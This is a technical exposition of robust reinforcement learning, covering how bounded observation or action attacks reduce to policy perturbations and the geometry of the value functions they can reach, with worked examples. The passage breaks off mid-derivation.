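# Bounded adversarial changes to a reinforcement learning policy and the value functions they can produce

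## What is a value function, and what does it mean to perturb a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The rule it learns, which assigns actions to situations, is called a policy. Engineers usually judge a policy by the reward it earns under ordinary conditions. This can be misleading, because camera noise, a worn motor or a deliberate attacker can make the agent deviate from its policy, and even a small deviation can eliminate most of the reward if it recurs at every step.

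The worst-case value is the reward that remains after the most damaging attack an adversary can make while keeping its changes small. For large systems, researchers usually can't compute this value exactly, but they can bound it. The reward left under any known attack is an upper bound, because the worst attack does at least as much damage. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted attack can push the reward below some floor, gives a lower bound. The worst-case value lies somewhere between the two.

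### From a policy to its value

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward with expected value r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. A policy could also depend on the full history, but the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) include a proof that no such policy earns more than the best one that depends only on the current state.

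A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes future rewards count for less than present ones by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35, and an agent that earns 1 at every step forever collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value function of π is the vector V^π whose entry V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward when the agent starts in state s and follows π.

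Finding it does not require adding up an infinite series. The value of a state is the reward the agent expects now plus the discounted value of wherever it lands next, which is the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action value Q^π(s,a), the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The value of a state is therefore the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An adversary lowers this average by moving probability from a higher-value action to a lower-value one.

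There is one such equation for each state, and all of them are linear in the unknown values. Let P^π be the matrix whose entry for the pair (s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and let r_π be the vector of expected one-step rewards. The equations then read V^π = r_π + γP^π V^π, and collecting the terms in V^π gives

V^π = (I − γP^π)^(-1) r_π

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because it equals the sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, whose terms shrink as γ^t. The matrix (P^π)^t in this sum holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps.

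Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) show in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* that the value functions this formula produces across all policies form a polytope, a finite union of convex bodies with flat faces. The formula is not linear in the policy, which appears both in r_π and inside the inverse, so doubling a change in the policy does not generally double the change in value.

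### A two-state example

An MDP with two states is enough to make all this concrete. In state A the agent can "work", which pays 1 and keeps it in A, or "slip", which pays 0 and moves it to B. In state B it can "recover", which pays 0 and moves it to A, or "stay", which pays 0 and leaves it in B. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. Two numbers describe any policy completely: x, the probability of work in A, and y, the probability of recover in B. The Bellman equations are

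V(A) = x(1 + 0.9 V(A)) + 0.9(1 − x) V(B)

V(B) = 0.9y V(A) + 0.9(1 − y) V(B)

Collecting the V(B) terms in the equation for B gives (0.1 + 0.9y) V(B) = 0.9y V(A), or V(B) = 9y V(A)/(1 + 9y). Put this into the equation for A and multiply through by 1 + 9y. The products of x and y on the left cancel, which leaves V(A)(1 + 0.9(y − x)) = x(1 + 9y), and so

V(A) = x(1 + 9y) / (1 + 0.9(y − x))

V(B) = 9xy / (1 + 0.9(y − x))

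Let the base policy, which is the agent's own policy before any interference, be x = y = 0.9. The denominator is then 1, and the values are V(A) = 8.19 and V(B) = 7.29. A flawless agent, with x = y = 1, would have values of 10 and 9. State B gives no reward, so its value comes entirely from the chance of returning to A. The action values under the base policy show how much a single mistake lowers the expected return. In A, the value of work is 8.371 and that of slip is 6.561, while in B, the value of recover is 7.371 and that of stay is 6.561.

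### Why attacks on observations and actions are changes of policy

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu et al., 2023) distinguishes four things an attacker can tamper with: the true state, the observation the agent receives, the action that reaches the environment, and the reward that comes back. Tampering with the true state puts the environment in a state it would not have reached, and tampering with the reward changes the number the agent receives. Neither amounts to a change of policy. Attacks on observations and actions do, because they can alter only which action the environment receives.

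Take an attacker who shows the agent h(s) when the true state is s. The agent draws its action from π(·|h(s)), and the environment then responds from s, the state it is really in. Someone who watched only the true states and the executed actions would see an agent following the policy

π_h(·|s) = π(·|h(s))

and could not tell that anyone had interfered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, use exactly this step: once the agent's policy and the attacker's function h are both fixed, they merge into a single policy, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies to it. The value under attack is (I − γP^π_h)^(-1) r_π_h, with the same environment and rewards as before. Any loss, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) puts the same point, comes from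 the agent choosing a poor action.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to actions, and their appendix covers three cases. When the attacker alters observations, the executed policy is π_h as above. When it alters the actions of a deterministic policy, it replaces the single action a for each state with some ã within distance ε. Since s determines a, the replacement also depends only on s, and the result is another deterministic policy. When the policy is stochastic, the attacker changes the distribution π(·|s) to another distribution Pr(·|s) at most ε away, and the agent in effect executes Pr(·|s). This holds even if the attacker sees the agent's random choice before replacing it, because the executed action, averaged over those choices, still has a distribution that depends only on the state.

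The equivalence requires that the agent not be learning during the attack and that the attacker respond to the same state by the same rule every time. Zhang and colleagues assume the second condition and point out that many known attacks satisfy it, since they depend only on the current input and on a network whose weights no longer change. An attacker who kept a record of earlier steps would produce a policy with a memory. The attacker's rule can be random. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the attacker draw the false observation from a distribution, and the executed policy is then the corresponding average of π(·|s̄) over the false observations s̄.

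Sun and colleagues give two practical reasons for translating false observations into changes to the policy. First, a false observation in an Atari video game is a whole image, while the resulting action distribution has at most 18 entries. Second, the effect of a changed policy on reward depends only on the environment, while the effect of a false observation also depends on the agent's neural network. The translation separates the question of what the attacker can make the agent do from the question of how that behaviour affects reward.

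In the two-state example, the harm an attacker can do depends on which actions it can make the agent take. Suppose the agent acts by pressing one of two buttons, and the left button means work in A and recover in B. The base policy then presses left with probability 0.9 in both states, so an attacker who shows A as B and B as A changes nothing. Now suppose the left button means work in A but stay in B. The base policy, still x = y = 0.9, presses left with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The same swap of observations now produces x = y = 0.1, and V(A) falls from 8.19 to 0.19. Without an attacker, the two agents have identical value functions. In a similar three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing once the attacker misreports every state, while a policy that acts at random everywhere is unaffected.

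An opposing player in a shared environment changes only its own actions, so the agent's policy does not change. How such a player relates to policy perturbation needs to be treated separately.

### Perturbation sets and budgets

The question would be trivial if the adversary could impose any policy, so the adversary is restricted to a perturbation set, the set of policies it can make the agent execute. The value functions of these policies form the reachable value set, and the worst-case value is the lowest of them. Value functions are vectors, so "lowest" means lowest in every state at once.

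The adversary's budget is a number that limits its changes, and it means little unless we know what distance is used to measure them. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the budget ε limits how far each coordinate of the observation may move at each step. Other budgets limit probabilities or cap the total interference over an episode. Whatever the distance, a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so increasing the budget can never improve the worst-case value. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) proves this for agents that only partially observe their state, and uses it to search efficiently for the largest budget that a policy can tolerate.

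Most papers use one of three sets. One is based on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, or equivalently the probability mass that must move to turn one into the other.

| Perturbation set | What the agent may execute in a given state | Probability of work in A (base policy 0.9, ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ball | any distribution within total variation distance ρ of its own | 0.80 to 1.00 |
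| Mixture (1 − ρ)π + ρπ′ | its own distribution with weight 1 − ρ, any other with weight ρ | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Set induced by a norm ball around the observation | its own response to any observation within distance ε of the true one | depends on the policy's response to nearby observations |

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced the mixture set, in which an adversary takes over the controls with probability ρ at each step, like a sudden push on a robot. For continuous actions, the paper also defines an adversary who adds a bounded disturbance to every action, which is more like a constant force on the robot. The first adversary mixes probabilities and the second mixes actions, so they affect behavior differently.

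Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* that every mixture lies within total variation distance ρ of the base policy. Some policies within that distance are not mixtures, as the table shows. A mixture keeps at least a fraction 1 − ρ of each action's original probability, so the probability of work cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An adversary limited only by total variation distance can take the full 0.1 from work and lower it to 0.80. The gap is small here, but if an action's base probability is 0.1, this adversary can remove the action entirely, while a mixture can lower its probability only to 0.09.

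No comparable formula exists for the set that an observation attack induces. The set contains only responses that the agent already gives to some nearby observation, so its size depends on how sharply the policy reacts to small changes in its input. If no observation within the budget shifts the action distribution by more than δ in total variation, the set fits inside the total variation ball of radius δ. It may fill very little of that ball, so a guarantee for the ball can be much more pessimistic than the attack warrants. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* excludes semantic changes, which alter the content of an observation and move it outside the norm ball of radius ε.

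The difficulty of the analysis also depends on whether the perturbation set is independent across states, meaning that the choice made in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Researchers call such a set "rectangular" because it is a Cartesian product of one set per state, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. With a total variation budget of 0.1 in each state, the adversary in the example may pick any x and any y between 0.8 and 1. If it instead had a total of 0.1 to divide between the states, a larger change to x would leave less for y, so the set would not be independent. Independence also fails when an attacker must use the same sensor offset in every state. All three sets in the table are independent across states when the budget applies separately in each state.

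The Bellman equation for a state involves the policy's probabilities in that state only, so an adversary who chooses independently in each state can minimise the value one state at a time. Grand-Clément shows, for uncertain transition probabilities, that these separate choices together give a single worst case for every starting state. Without independence, the task can become intractable. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports that deciding whether the worst-case value exceeds a given number is then strongly NP-hard, even when the set of possible transition probabilities is a convex polyhedron. Perturbed policies generate only a special family of transition probabilities, so this result suggests but does not prove that the problem is also hard for an adversary whose policy changes are linked across states.

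## Which value functions can be reached when the policy is unrestricted?

An adversary with an unlimited budget can make the agent execute any policy, so the set of reachable value functions is as large as the MDP allows. In an MDP with two states, each value function is a pair of numbers and can be plotted as a point. Dadashi and colleagues plotted the set for several such MDPs, using 50,000 random policies for each. The shapes had straight edges, though some had dents and others narrowed to a bottleneck. Their polytope theorem establishes that, for every MDP with finitely many states and actions, the set is closed, bounded and connected but need not be convex.

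Straight edges are surprising because the value function does not depend linearly on the policy. The explanation starts with the effect of changing the policy in a single state.

### Changing the policy in one state

Let π₀ and π₁ be two policies that agree everywhere except in state s, and let π_μ be the mixture that gives weight 1 − μ to the first and μ to the second. Moving from π₀ to π_μ changes the average action value in s by μg, where

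g = Σ_a [π₁(a|s) − π₀(a|s)] Q₀(s,a)

and Q₀ is the action value under π₀. Subtracting the two policies' Bellman equations shows that the total change in value is this gain multiplied by the number of times it occurs:

V_μ − V₀ = μg C_μ

Here C_μ is the column of (I − γP_μ)^(-1) corresponding to s. Its entry for a state s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s by an agent that starts in s′ and follows π_μ. No entry can be negative, so no state loses value if g is positive, and no state gains value if g is negative. Only states from which the agent never reaches s keep the same value.

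All of these changes also point in the same direction. An agent that starts in s′ must first reach s, and its choice of action in s does not affect how it gets there. The choice affects only how often the agent returns to s. Changing it therefore multiplies every entry of the column by the same factor, which changes the column's length but not its direction.

The Sherman–Morrison formula supplies the factor. It updates the inverse of a matrix after a change that equals one column times one row. A policy change in a single state has this form, because it alters only one row of P. Let d be row s of P₁ − P₀, and let c = γ d·C₀. The formula gives C_μ = C₀/(1 − μc), and so

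V_μ = V₀ + [μg / (1 − μc)] C₀

The mixing weight μ now appears only in the number in brackets. The denominator is a ratio of two visit counts, so it is always positive, and the bracketed number changes in only one direction as μ goes from 0 to 1. The value function therefore moves along a straight segment from V₀ to V₁ without turning back.

The value function does not move at a constant rate as the action probability changes, however. In the two-state example, if the probability of recover stays at y = 0.9 and the probability of work, x, rises from 0 to 1, the value function (V(A), V(B)) moves from (0, 0) to (10, 8.90). At x = 0.5 it has covered only a third of the distance, with V(A) = 3.35. Working keeps the agent in A, so a higher x increases both the expected reward per visit to A and the number of visits. The value can also rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Dadashi and colleagues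 give an example in which the agent either waits for no reward or collects a reward of 1 and stops. With γ = 0.9, an agent that collects with probability one half at each step already gets 91% of the full value, because a missed collection only delays the reward.

The line theorem of Dadashi and colleagues extends this to any number of actions. The value functions of all policies that differ only in s form a single segment, and each end is the value function of a policy that always takes the same action in s. Suppose a policy at the lower end chooses some action a in s with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This policy is a mixture of one that always takes a in s and one that never does. As the probability of a rises from 0 to 1, the value either moves strictly in one direction or stays constant. If it moved, one of those two policies would have a value below the lower end, which is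 impossible. The value is therefore constant, so the policy that always takes a in s is also at the lower end.

An adversary that controls one state, or all of them, therefore loses nothing by forcing a single action in each state it controls. Dadashi and colleagues recall the classic result that one corner of the set, the optimal value function, is at least as high as every other point in every state, and that some deterministic policy attains it. Reversing the sign of all rewards shows that some deterministic policy also attains a lowest corner, which is the worst-case value for an unlimited adversary.

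### Mixing policies that differ in several states

When two policies differ in two or more states, mixing them changes several rows of P at once, so the Sherman–Morrison formula has to be applied once per row. The change in one state's row can alter the direction of the inverse matrix's column for another state. The direction in which the value function moves then depends on the mixing weight μ, and its path can curve. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that if the policies differ in k states, each value along the mixture is a ratio of polynomials in μ of degree at most k.

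The two-state example has such a curve. One policy slips in A and recovers in B, and another works in A and stays in B. Giving the second policy weight μ in both states means x = μ and y = 1 − μ, so that

V(A) = μ(10 − 9μ) / (1.9 − 1.8μ)

V(B) = 9μ(1 − μ) / (1.9 − 1.8μ)

Starting from B, both original policies earn no reward, because the first returns to A but never works there and the second never leaves B. A mixture of the two sometimes returns to A and works there, so V(B) rises to about 3.13 near μ = 0.81 and then falls back to 0. Giving more weight to a fixed attack policy therefore does not always lower the reward, although a larger attack budget never helps the agent against the best available attack.

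Curved paths like this one stay inside the set and do not determine its edges. We can also turn any policy into any other by changing it one state at a time, and the value function then follows a chain of straight segments, at most one per state.

### Why the boundary is flat

Dadashi and colleagues derive the polytope from the line theorem. If a value function can't come from any policy that is deterministic in at least one state, then a policy that produces it can shift probability both ways in every state. Each shift moves the value function along that state's column of an invertible matrix. Because the columns are independent, the value function can move a little way in any direction without leaving the set, so it lies in the interior. Every point on the boundary must therefore come from a policy that is deterministic in at least one state.

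Always taking action a in state s imposes one linear equation on the value function:

V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

This equation describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. Each pair of state and action gives one hyperplane, so finitely many hyperplanes contain the entire boundary. Within each hyperplane, the choice in one state is fixed, and the same argument applies to the remaining states until none is left. A bounded, closed set whose boundary lies in finitely many hyperplanes at every stage is a polytope.

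Wu and De Loera (2022), in *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the same hyperplanes bound the convex region that linear programming searches for the optimal value function. The region and the reachable set meet only at that value function. Wu and De Loera also observe that some corners of the reachable set may not be values of deterministic policies, and some deterministic policies may have values that are not corners. But all reachable values lie in the convex hull of the deterministic policies' values, the smallest convex set that contains them.

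### One hyperplane per state

Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, reach the polytope by a more direct route, which also describes it explicitly. They read the Bellman equation for a single state as a condition on an arbitrary vector v:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Once the agent's action distribution in a state s is fixed, the vectors that satisfy the Bellman equation for s form a hyperplane. A complete policy gives one hyperplane for each state. These hyperplanes meet at exactly one point, the policy's value function, because the full system of Bellman equations has exactly one solution.

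The reachable set consists of these meeting points for all policies. Because the action distribution in each state can vary independently of the others, the same set results from taking the union of the hyperplanes of all action distributions in each state, then intersecting these unions across states. A vector is therefore reachable if, in every state, it lies on the hyperplane of some action distribution.

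This is easy to check. Call the expression in square brackets the one-step value of action a: the reward now plus the discounted value that v assigns to the next state. The condition requires some weighted average of the one-step values to equal v(s). If one action's one-step value is at or above v(s) and another's is at or below it, a suitable mixture of the two hits v(s) exactly. If all of them lie strictly on the same side, no mixture can. The reachable set therefore consists of all vectors v that satisfy

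min_a [one-step value of a] ≤ v(s) ≤ max_a [one-step value of a]

in every state s. Only single actions appear in these inequalities, which is why deterministic choices suffice to describe the boundary, even though infinitely many stochastic policies fill the set.

Testing one vector takes little computation, but listing the convex pieces may take a lot. Each piece corresponds to choosing, in every state, one action for the upper inequality and one for the lower, so there can be up to |A|^(2|S|) pieces for |S| states and |A| actions. With ten states and four actions, a test needs 40 one-step values, while the bound on the number of pieces is about a trillion. Many of those pieces are empty or overlap.

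In the two-state example, the one-step values in A are 1 + 0.9V(A) for work and 0.9V(B) for slip. In B they are 0.9V(A) for recover and 0.9V(B) for stay. Setting the value of each state equal to each of its one-step values gives four lines:

| Deterministic choice | Line it fixes | Part of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Work in A | V(A) = 10 | the edge from (10, 0) to (10, 9) |
| Slip in A | V(A) = 0.9V(B) | the corner (0, 0) only |
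| Recover in B | V(B) = 0.9V(A) | the edge from (0, 0) to (10, 9) |
| Stay in B | V(B) = 0 | the edge from (0, 0) to (10, 0) |

The inequalities reduce to V(A) ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ V(B) ≤ 0.9V(A), which describe the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 9). There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because every policy that always slips (x = 0) has the value function (0, 0), whatever it does in B. The base policy, at (8.19, 7.29), lies just below the upper edge. An unlimited adversary can take away all of its reward.

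The test also gives the policy behind a reachable vector. For (5, 4), the one-step values in A are 5.5 and 3.6, so the policy must choose work with probability 0.74 to average 5. In B they are 4.5 and 3.6, so it must choose recover with probability 0.44 to average 4. The vector (5, 4.8) fails because the one-step values in B are 4.5 and 4.32, both below 4.8. No policy can make B worth 4.8 when A is worth 5, because an agent in B earns no reward until it returns to A.

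The hyperplanes for all state-action pairs divide the space into cells. Wu and De Loera conjectured that the reachable set contains each full-dimensional cell either entirely or not at all, and the inequalities imply that this is true. Inside a cell, no one-step value crosses v(s), so either all of the cell's points satisfy the inequalities or none do.

Wang and colleagues developed the state-by-state method because they could not find a counterpart of the line theorem for problems where an adversary also chooses the transition probabilities. In those problems the hyperplanes become the surfaces of cones, but intersecting across states still works if the adversary chooses independently in each state. The shape of the reachable set also depends on whether the policy can be chosen independently in each state. An agent that sees only part of its state must choose actions with the same probabilities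 in states it cannot tell apart. Anderson and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* that the reachable set is then described by polynomial inequalities and may have curved boundaries. A budget restricts the policy differently, and its effect on the shape depends on whether it applies separately in each state.

### A set that is not convex

The triangle is convex, but a problem of the same size can produce a set that is not. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a small model of engine replacement. A manager sees that a bus engine has low or high mileage and decides whether to keep it or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage in the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and always leads to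 low mileage. The discount factor is again 0.9, and the four deterministic policies have these values:

| At low mileage | At high mileage | V(low) | V(high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | replace | 5.34 | 4.31 |
| keep | keep | 3.45 | 2.00 |
| replace | keep | −5.00 | 2.00 |
| replace | replace | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The convex hull of these four points has an area of 39.36, but Rawat finds that the reachable set covers 28.00, so more than a quarter of the hull is unreachable.

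The inequalities from the previous subsection give the exact shape, which is two triangles that touch at (2.78, 2). The larger triangle has its other corners at (−5, −5) and (−5, 2). The smaller is thin and has its other corners at (3.45, 2) and (5.34, 4.31). Their areas are 27.22 and 0.78, which add up to Rawat's figure. No deterministic policy attains the shared corner.

The pinch occurs because the better action at high mileage depends on what the manager does at low mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine forever is worth 2. Replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9V(low), which exceeds 2 only if V(low) is above 2.78. Replacing at high mileage therefore raises both values if the manager rarely replaces low-mileage engines, but lowers both if the manager replaces them so often that new engines are wasted. When the manager replaces about 32% of low-mileage engines, the choice at high mileage makes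 no difference, and the segment from the line theorem shrinks to the point where the triangles meet. In the work-and-slip example, by contrast, recover is never worse than stay, whatever the agent does in A.

Dadashi and colleagues found similar bottlenecks in their own examples. They ran several standard learning algorithms on one such MDP and saw no sign that the bottleneck slowed learning.

Some calculations produce intermediate value functions that no policy can reach. Value iteration, a standard method for finding the optimal value function, repeatedly replaces each state's value with the largest of its one-step values. When Rawat starts it at (−5, −5), the first thirteen results lie outside the reachable set. The first is (−3.5, −4.3). At high mileage, the one-step values for this vector are −3.67 for keep and −3.65 for replace, so −4.3 is too low for any policy. An intermediate result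 therefore doesn't show that some attack can push the agent's value that low.

Non-convexity also means that the average of two reachable value functions may be unreachable. Rawat averages the value functions of two policies, one that keeps at low mileage and replaces at high mileage, and one that does the opposite. The midpoint is (0.17, 3.16), and the nearest reachable value function is 1.155 away. A manager could still obtain these average values by tossing a coin once at the start and following one of the two policies forever, but this requires remembering the toss, and the reachable set covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. An attacker who switches at random between two attacks from one episode to the next can likewise produce averages outside the set. Such switching cannot push values below the lowest corner, here (−5, −5), because an average is never lower than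 both of its parts.

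## What shape does the reachable set take when the adversary must stay near a base policy?

In each state s, an adversary with a budget must pick its action distribution from a limited set D(s), such as the distributions within total variation distance 0.1 of the agent's own. The inequalities for an unlimited adversary still hold if averages over the distributions in D(s) replace single actions. The flat edges remain only for some budgets, and one published theorem is stated too strongly to be true.

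### The condition for a reachable value function

Assume for now that the perturbation set is independent across states. Take any vector V with one entry per state, and write the one-step value of action a in state s as

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

As before, V is reachable if and only if, in every state s, some distribution in D(s) gives an average one-step value equal to V(s). The choices are independent across states, so these distributions together form an allowed policy. V is the only solution of that policy's Bellman equations.

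If D(s) is closed and connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, its averages fill a whole interval, because the average changes continuously with the distribution. A vector V is then reachable exactly when

min_p Σ_a p(a) q(s,a) ≤ V(s) ≤ max_p Σ_a p(a) q(s,a)

in every state s, where p ranges over D(s). For an unlimited adversary, D(s) contains every distribution and single actions attain both extremes, which gives back the earlier inequalities. Anderson and Montúfar reach that unlimited version by a different route, from the theory of linear equations whose coefficients are known only to lie in certain intervals.

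### Why only the convex hull counts

The average Σ_a p(a) q(s,a) is linear in p, so its minimum and maximum over D(s) equal those over the convex hull of D(s). Two connected sets with the same hull therefore produce the same reachable value functions. In an observation attack, D(s) contains the agent's responses to all observations near the true one. This set may be thin and twisted, but only its convex hull affects the value. Sun and colleagues show that the set is closed and connected whenever the policy is a continuous function of its input, because the norm ball of permitted observations is too.

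An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action is not continuous in this sense, because a small change in the input can switch its action. D(s) then consists of separate points, and the averages can have gaps between them. Suppose the agent in the work-and-slip example always works and always recovers, and an attacker can reverse its action in either state. If the attacker treats each state the same way every time, it can produce only three value functions: (10, 9), (10, 0) and (0, 0).

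An adversary that draws the false observation at random, like the one in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), can produce any mixture of the agent's individual responses, so D(s) expands to its convex hull. In the example, this adversary can reach the entire triangle between the three points. Randomising does no additional damage, because the adversary could already reach the lowest average in each state without it.

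### The work-and-slip example with a budget

Let the base policy again work and recover with probability 0.9, and give the adversary a total variation budget of 0.1 in each state. Both probabilities can then lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1. In A, the one-step values are 1 + 0.9V(A) for work and 0.9V(B) for slip. Work is the better action, so the lowest permitted average gives it weight 0.8 and the highest gives it weight 1:

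0.8(1 + 0.9V(A)) + 0.2 × 0.9V(B) ≤ V(A) ≤ 1 + 0.9V(A)

The same step in B gives

0.8 × 0.9V(A) + 0.2 × 0.9V(B) ≤ V(B) ≤ 0.9V(A)

Each inequality contributes one straight edge.

| Limit on the policy | Line | Edge of the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Work with probability 1 | V(A) = 10 | (10, 8.78) to (10, 9) |
| Work with probability 0.8 | 0.28V(A) = 0.8 + 0.18V(B) | (6.56, 5.76) to (6.78, 6.10) |
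| Recover with probability 1 | V(B) = 0.9V(A) | (6.78, 6.10) to (10, 9) |
| Recover with probability 0.8 | 0.82V(B) = 0.72V(A) | (6.56, 5.76) to (10, 8.78) |

The reachable set is a long, thin quadrilateral around the base policy's value function, (8.19, 7.29). The adversary reaches its lowest corner, (6.56, 5.76), by reducing both probabilities to 0.8. The allowed policies fill 4% of the (x, y) square of all policies, but their value functions cover only about 1.4% of the triangle an unlimited adversary can reach.

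Changing the distance measure changes the reachable set's shape. If the adversary instead takes control with probability 0.1 at each step, the probabilities of work and recover range from 0.81 to 0.91, and the corners are (6.71, 5.90), (6.83, 6.09), (8.29, 7.29) and (8.36, 7.45). The lowest corner hardly changes, but the highest drops from (10, 9) to (8.36, 7.45). This adversary can do nearly as much harm here as one limited only by total variation distance, but it can't correct many of the agent's own mistakes.

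### Which budgets give flat edges

With more than two actions, the permitted interval depends on the spread of the one-step values. An adversary changes the average most by moving probability between the best and the worst actions, and the distance that defines the budget determines how much it can move. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the measures of spread that arise for uncertain transition probabilities, and the same calculation works for action probabilities. The table applies when the budget is too small to push any action's probability below zero.

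| Budget in each state | Largest change in the average one-step value, up or down | Shape of D(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most ρ | ρ × (highest one-step value − lowest) | finitely many corners |
| Each action's probability changes by at most ρ | ρ × (sum of the upper half of the one-step values − sum of the lower half) | finitely many corners |
| Euclidean distance at most ρ | ρ × √(sum of squared deviations from the mean one-step value) | round |

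With an odd number of actions, the middle one-step value in the second row belongs to neither half.

When the hull of D(s) has finitely many corners, the reachable set is a polytope. Each corner is a fixed distribution over actions, so it behaves like a new action. In the example, "work with probability 0.8, otherwise slip" has an expected reward of 0.8 and its own transition probabilities. A bounded adversary in the original MDP can therefore reach the same value functions as an unlimited adversary in an MDP whose actions are the corners. This second MDP has finitely many actions, so the polytope theorem of Dadashi and colleagues applies to it.

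A total variation ball has one corner for every way of moving the full ρ from one action to another, so it has six corners for three actions and 306 for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller. With K corners per state, the polytope has up to K^(2|S|) convex pieces.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities. Only the extreme points of the convex hull of its options affect the set of worst-case values. They call this set of values a polytope only when the hull has flat faces and the adversary chooses separately for each state and action.

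### Pushing the policy as far as possible

Sun and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that at least one worst-case policy always lies on what they call the outermost boundary of the perturbation set. A policy is on this boundary if, in every state, the adversary has pushed the agent's action distribution as far as the budget permits in the direction it chose.

The proof uses the fact that the value moves in only one direction as the policy changes along a line in a single state. Suppose a worst-case policy stops short of the limit in state s. Compare it with two policies that match it in every other state. In s, one restores the agent's own distribution and the other continues to the limit. The first is always permitted because the adversary can leave an observation alone. The worst-case policy lies between the two in policy space, so its value lies between theirs. Restoring the agent's distribution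 can't lower the value below the worst case, so continuing to the limit can't raise it. The adversary can repeat this in each state until the policy reaches the outermost boundary.

As written, the definition excludes any policy that leaves the agent's distribution unchanged in some state, because extending a change of zero never leaves the set. Such states must count as already at the limit, since the agent's unaltered behavior there may already be the most harmful permitted.

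How much the theorem narrows the search depends on the budget. In the work-and-slip example, the outermost boundary contains nine policies, because each of the two probabilities must be 0.8, 0.9 or 1. With three actions and a total variation budget, the boundary includes the whole perimeter of a hexagon in each state, although one of the six corners always gives the lowest average. Searching only the corners therefore leaves fewer policies to check, if someone can list them. Nobody has such a list for an observation attack on a neural network. Sun and colleagues use the weaker result because an attack can try to push the network's output in a given direction without knowing the set's shape.

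### The polytope theorems and where they fail

Sun and colleagues also claim that the value functions of all policies an observation attack can induce form a polytope, possibly a non-convex one (Theorem 12). They derive this from the more general claim that the value functions of any closed and connected set of policies form a polytope (Theorem 13).

Theorem 13 is false, and the curved path from the previous section is enough to show it. Mixing a policy that slips and recovers with one that works and stays gives x = μ and y = 1 − μ. These policies form a straight segment, which is closed and connected. Eliminating μ from the two Bellman equations leaves

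90V(A) − 9V(A)² = 100V(B) − 9V(B)²

as a condition that all their value functions satisfy. It describes a hyperbola, and the value functions trace an arc of it from (0, 0) to (10, 0). A curved arc is not a finite union of bodies with flat faces. Dadashi and colleagues, whose proof Sun and colleagues adapt, had already plotted similar curves for mixtures of two policies.

This does not yet refute Theorem 12, because the probabilities in A and B vary together along the segment, whereas an observation attack can change the probabilities in each state separately. To test Theorem 12, we need a set that is independent across states and has no finite list of corners, and the simplest choice is a disc.

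### A curved edge, worked out

Suppose an agent in state 1 has three actions: end the episode with reward 0, end it with reward 1, or go to state 2 for no immediate reward. The base policy gives each action probability 1/3, and the adversary may replace it with any distribution within Euclidean distance ρ = 0.2. The allowed distributions form a disc inside the triangle of all distributions. The disc does not touch the triangle's sides, because every action keeps a probability of at least 0.17.

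In state 2 the agent ends the episode with a reward of either 0 or 1/γ, and the adversary controls this choice completely. The discounted value of going to state 2, x = γV(2), can then be any number from 0 to 1.

The one-step values in state 1 are 0, 1 and x, and their average under the base policy is (1 + x)/3. The adversary adds a vector d to the probabilities. Its entries sum to zero and its length is at most ρ, and it changes the average by

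d₁ × 0 + d₂ × 1 + d₃ × x

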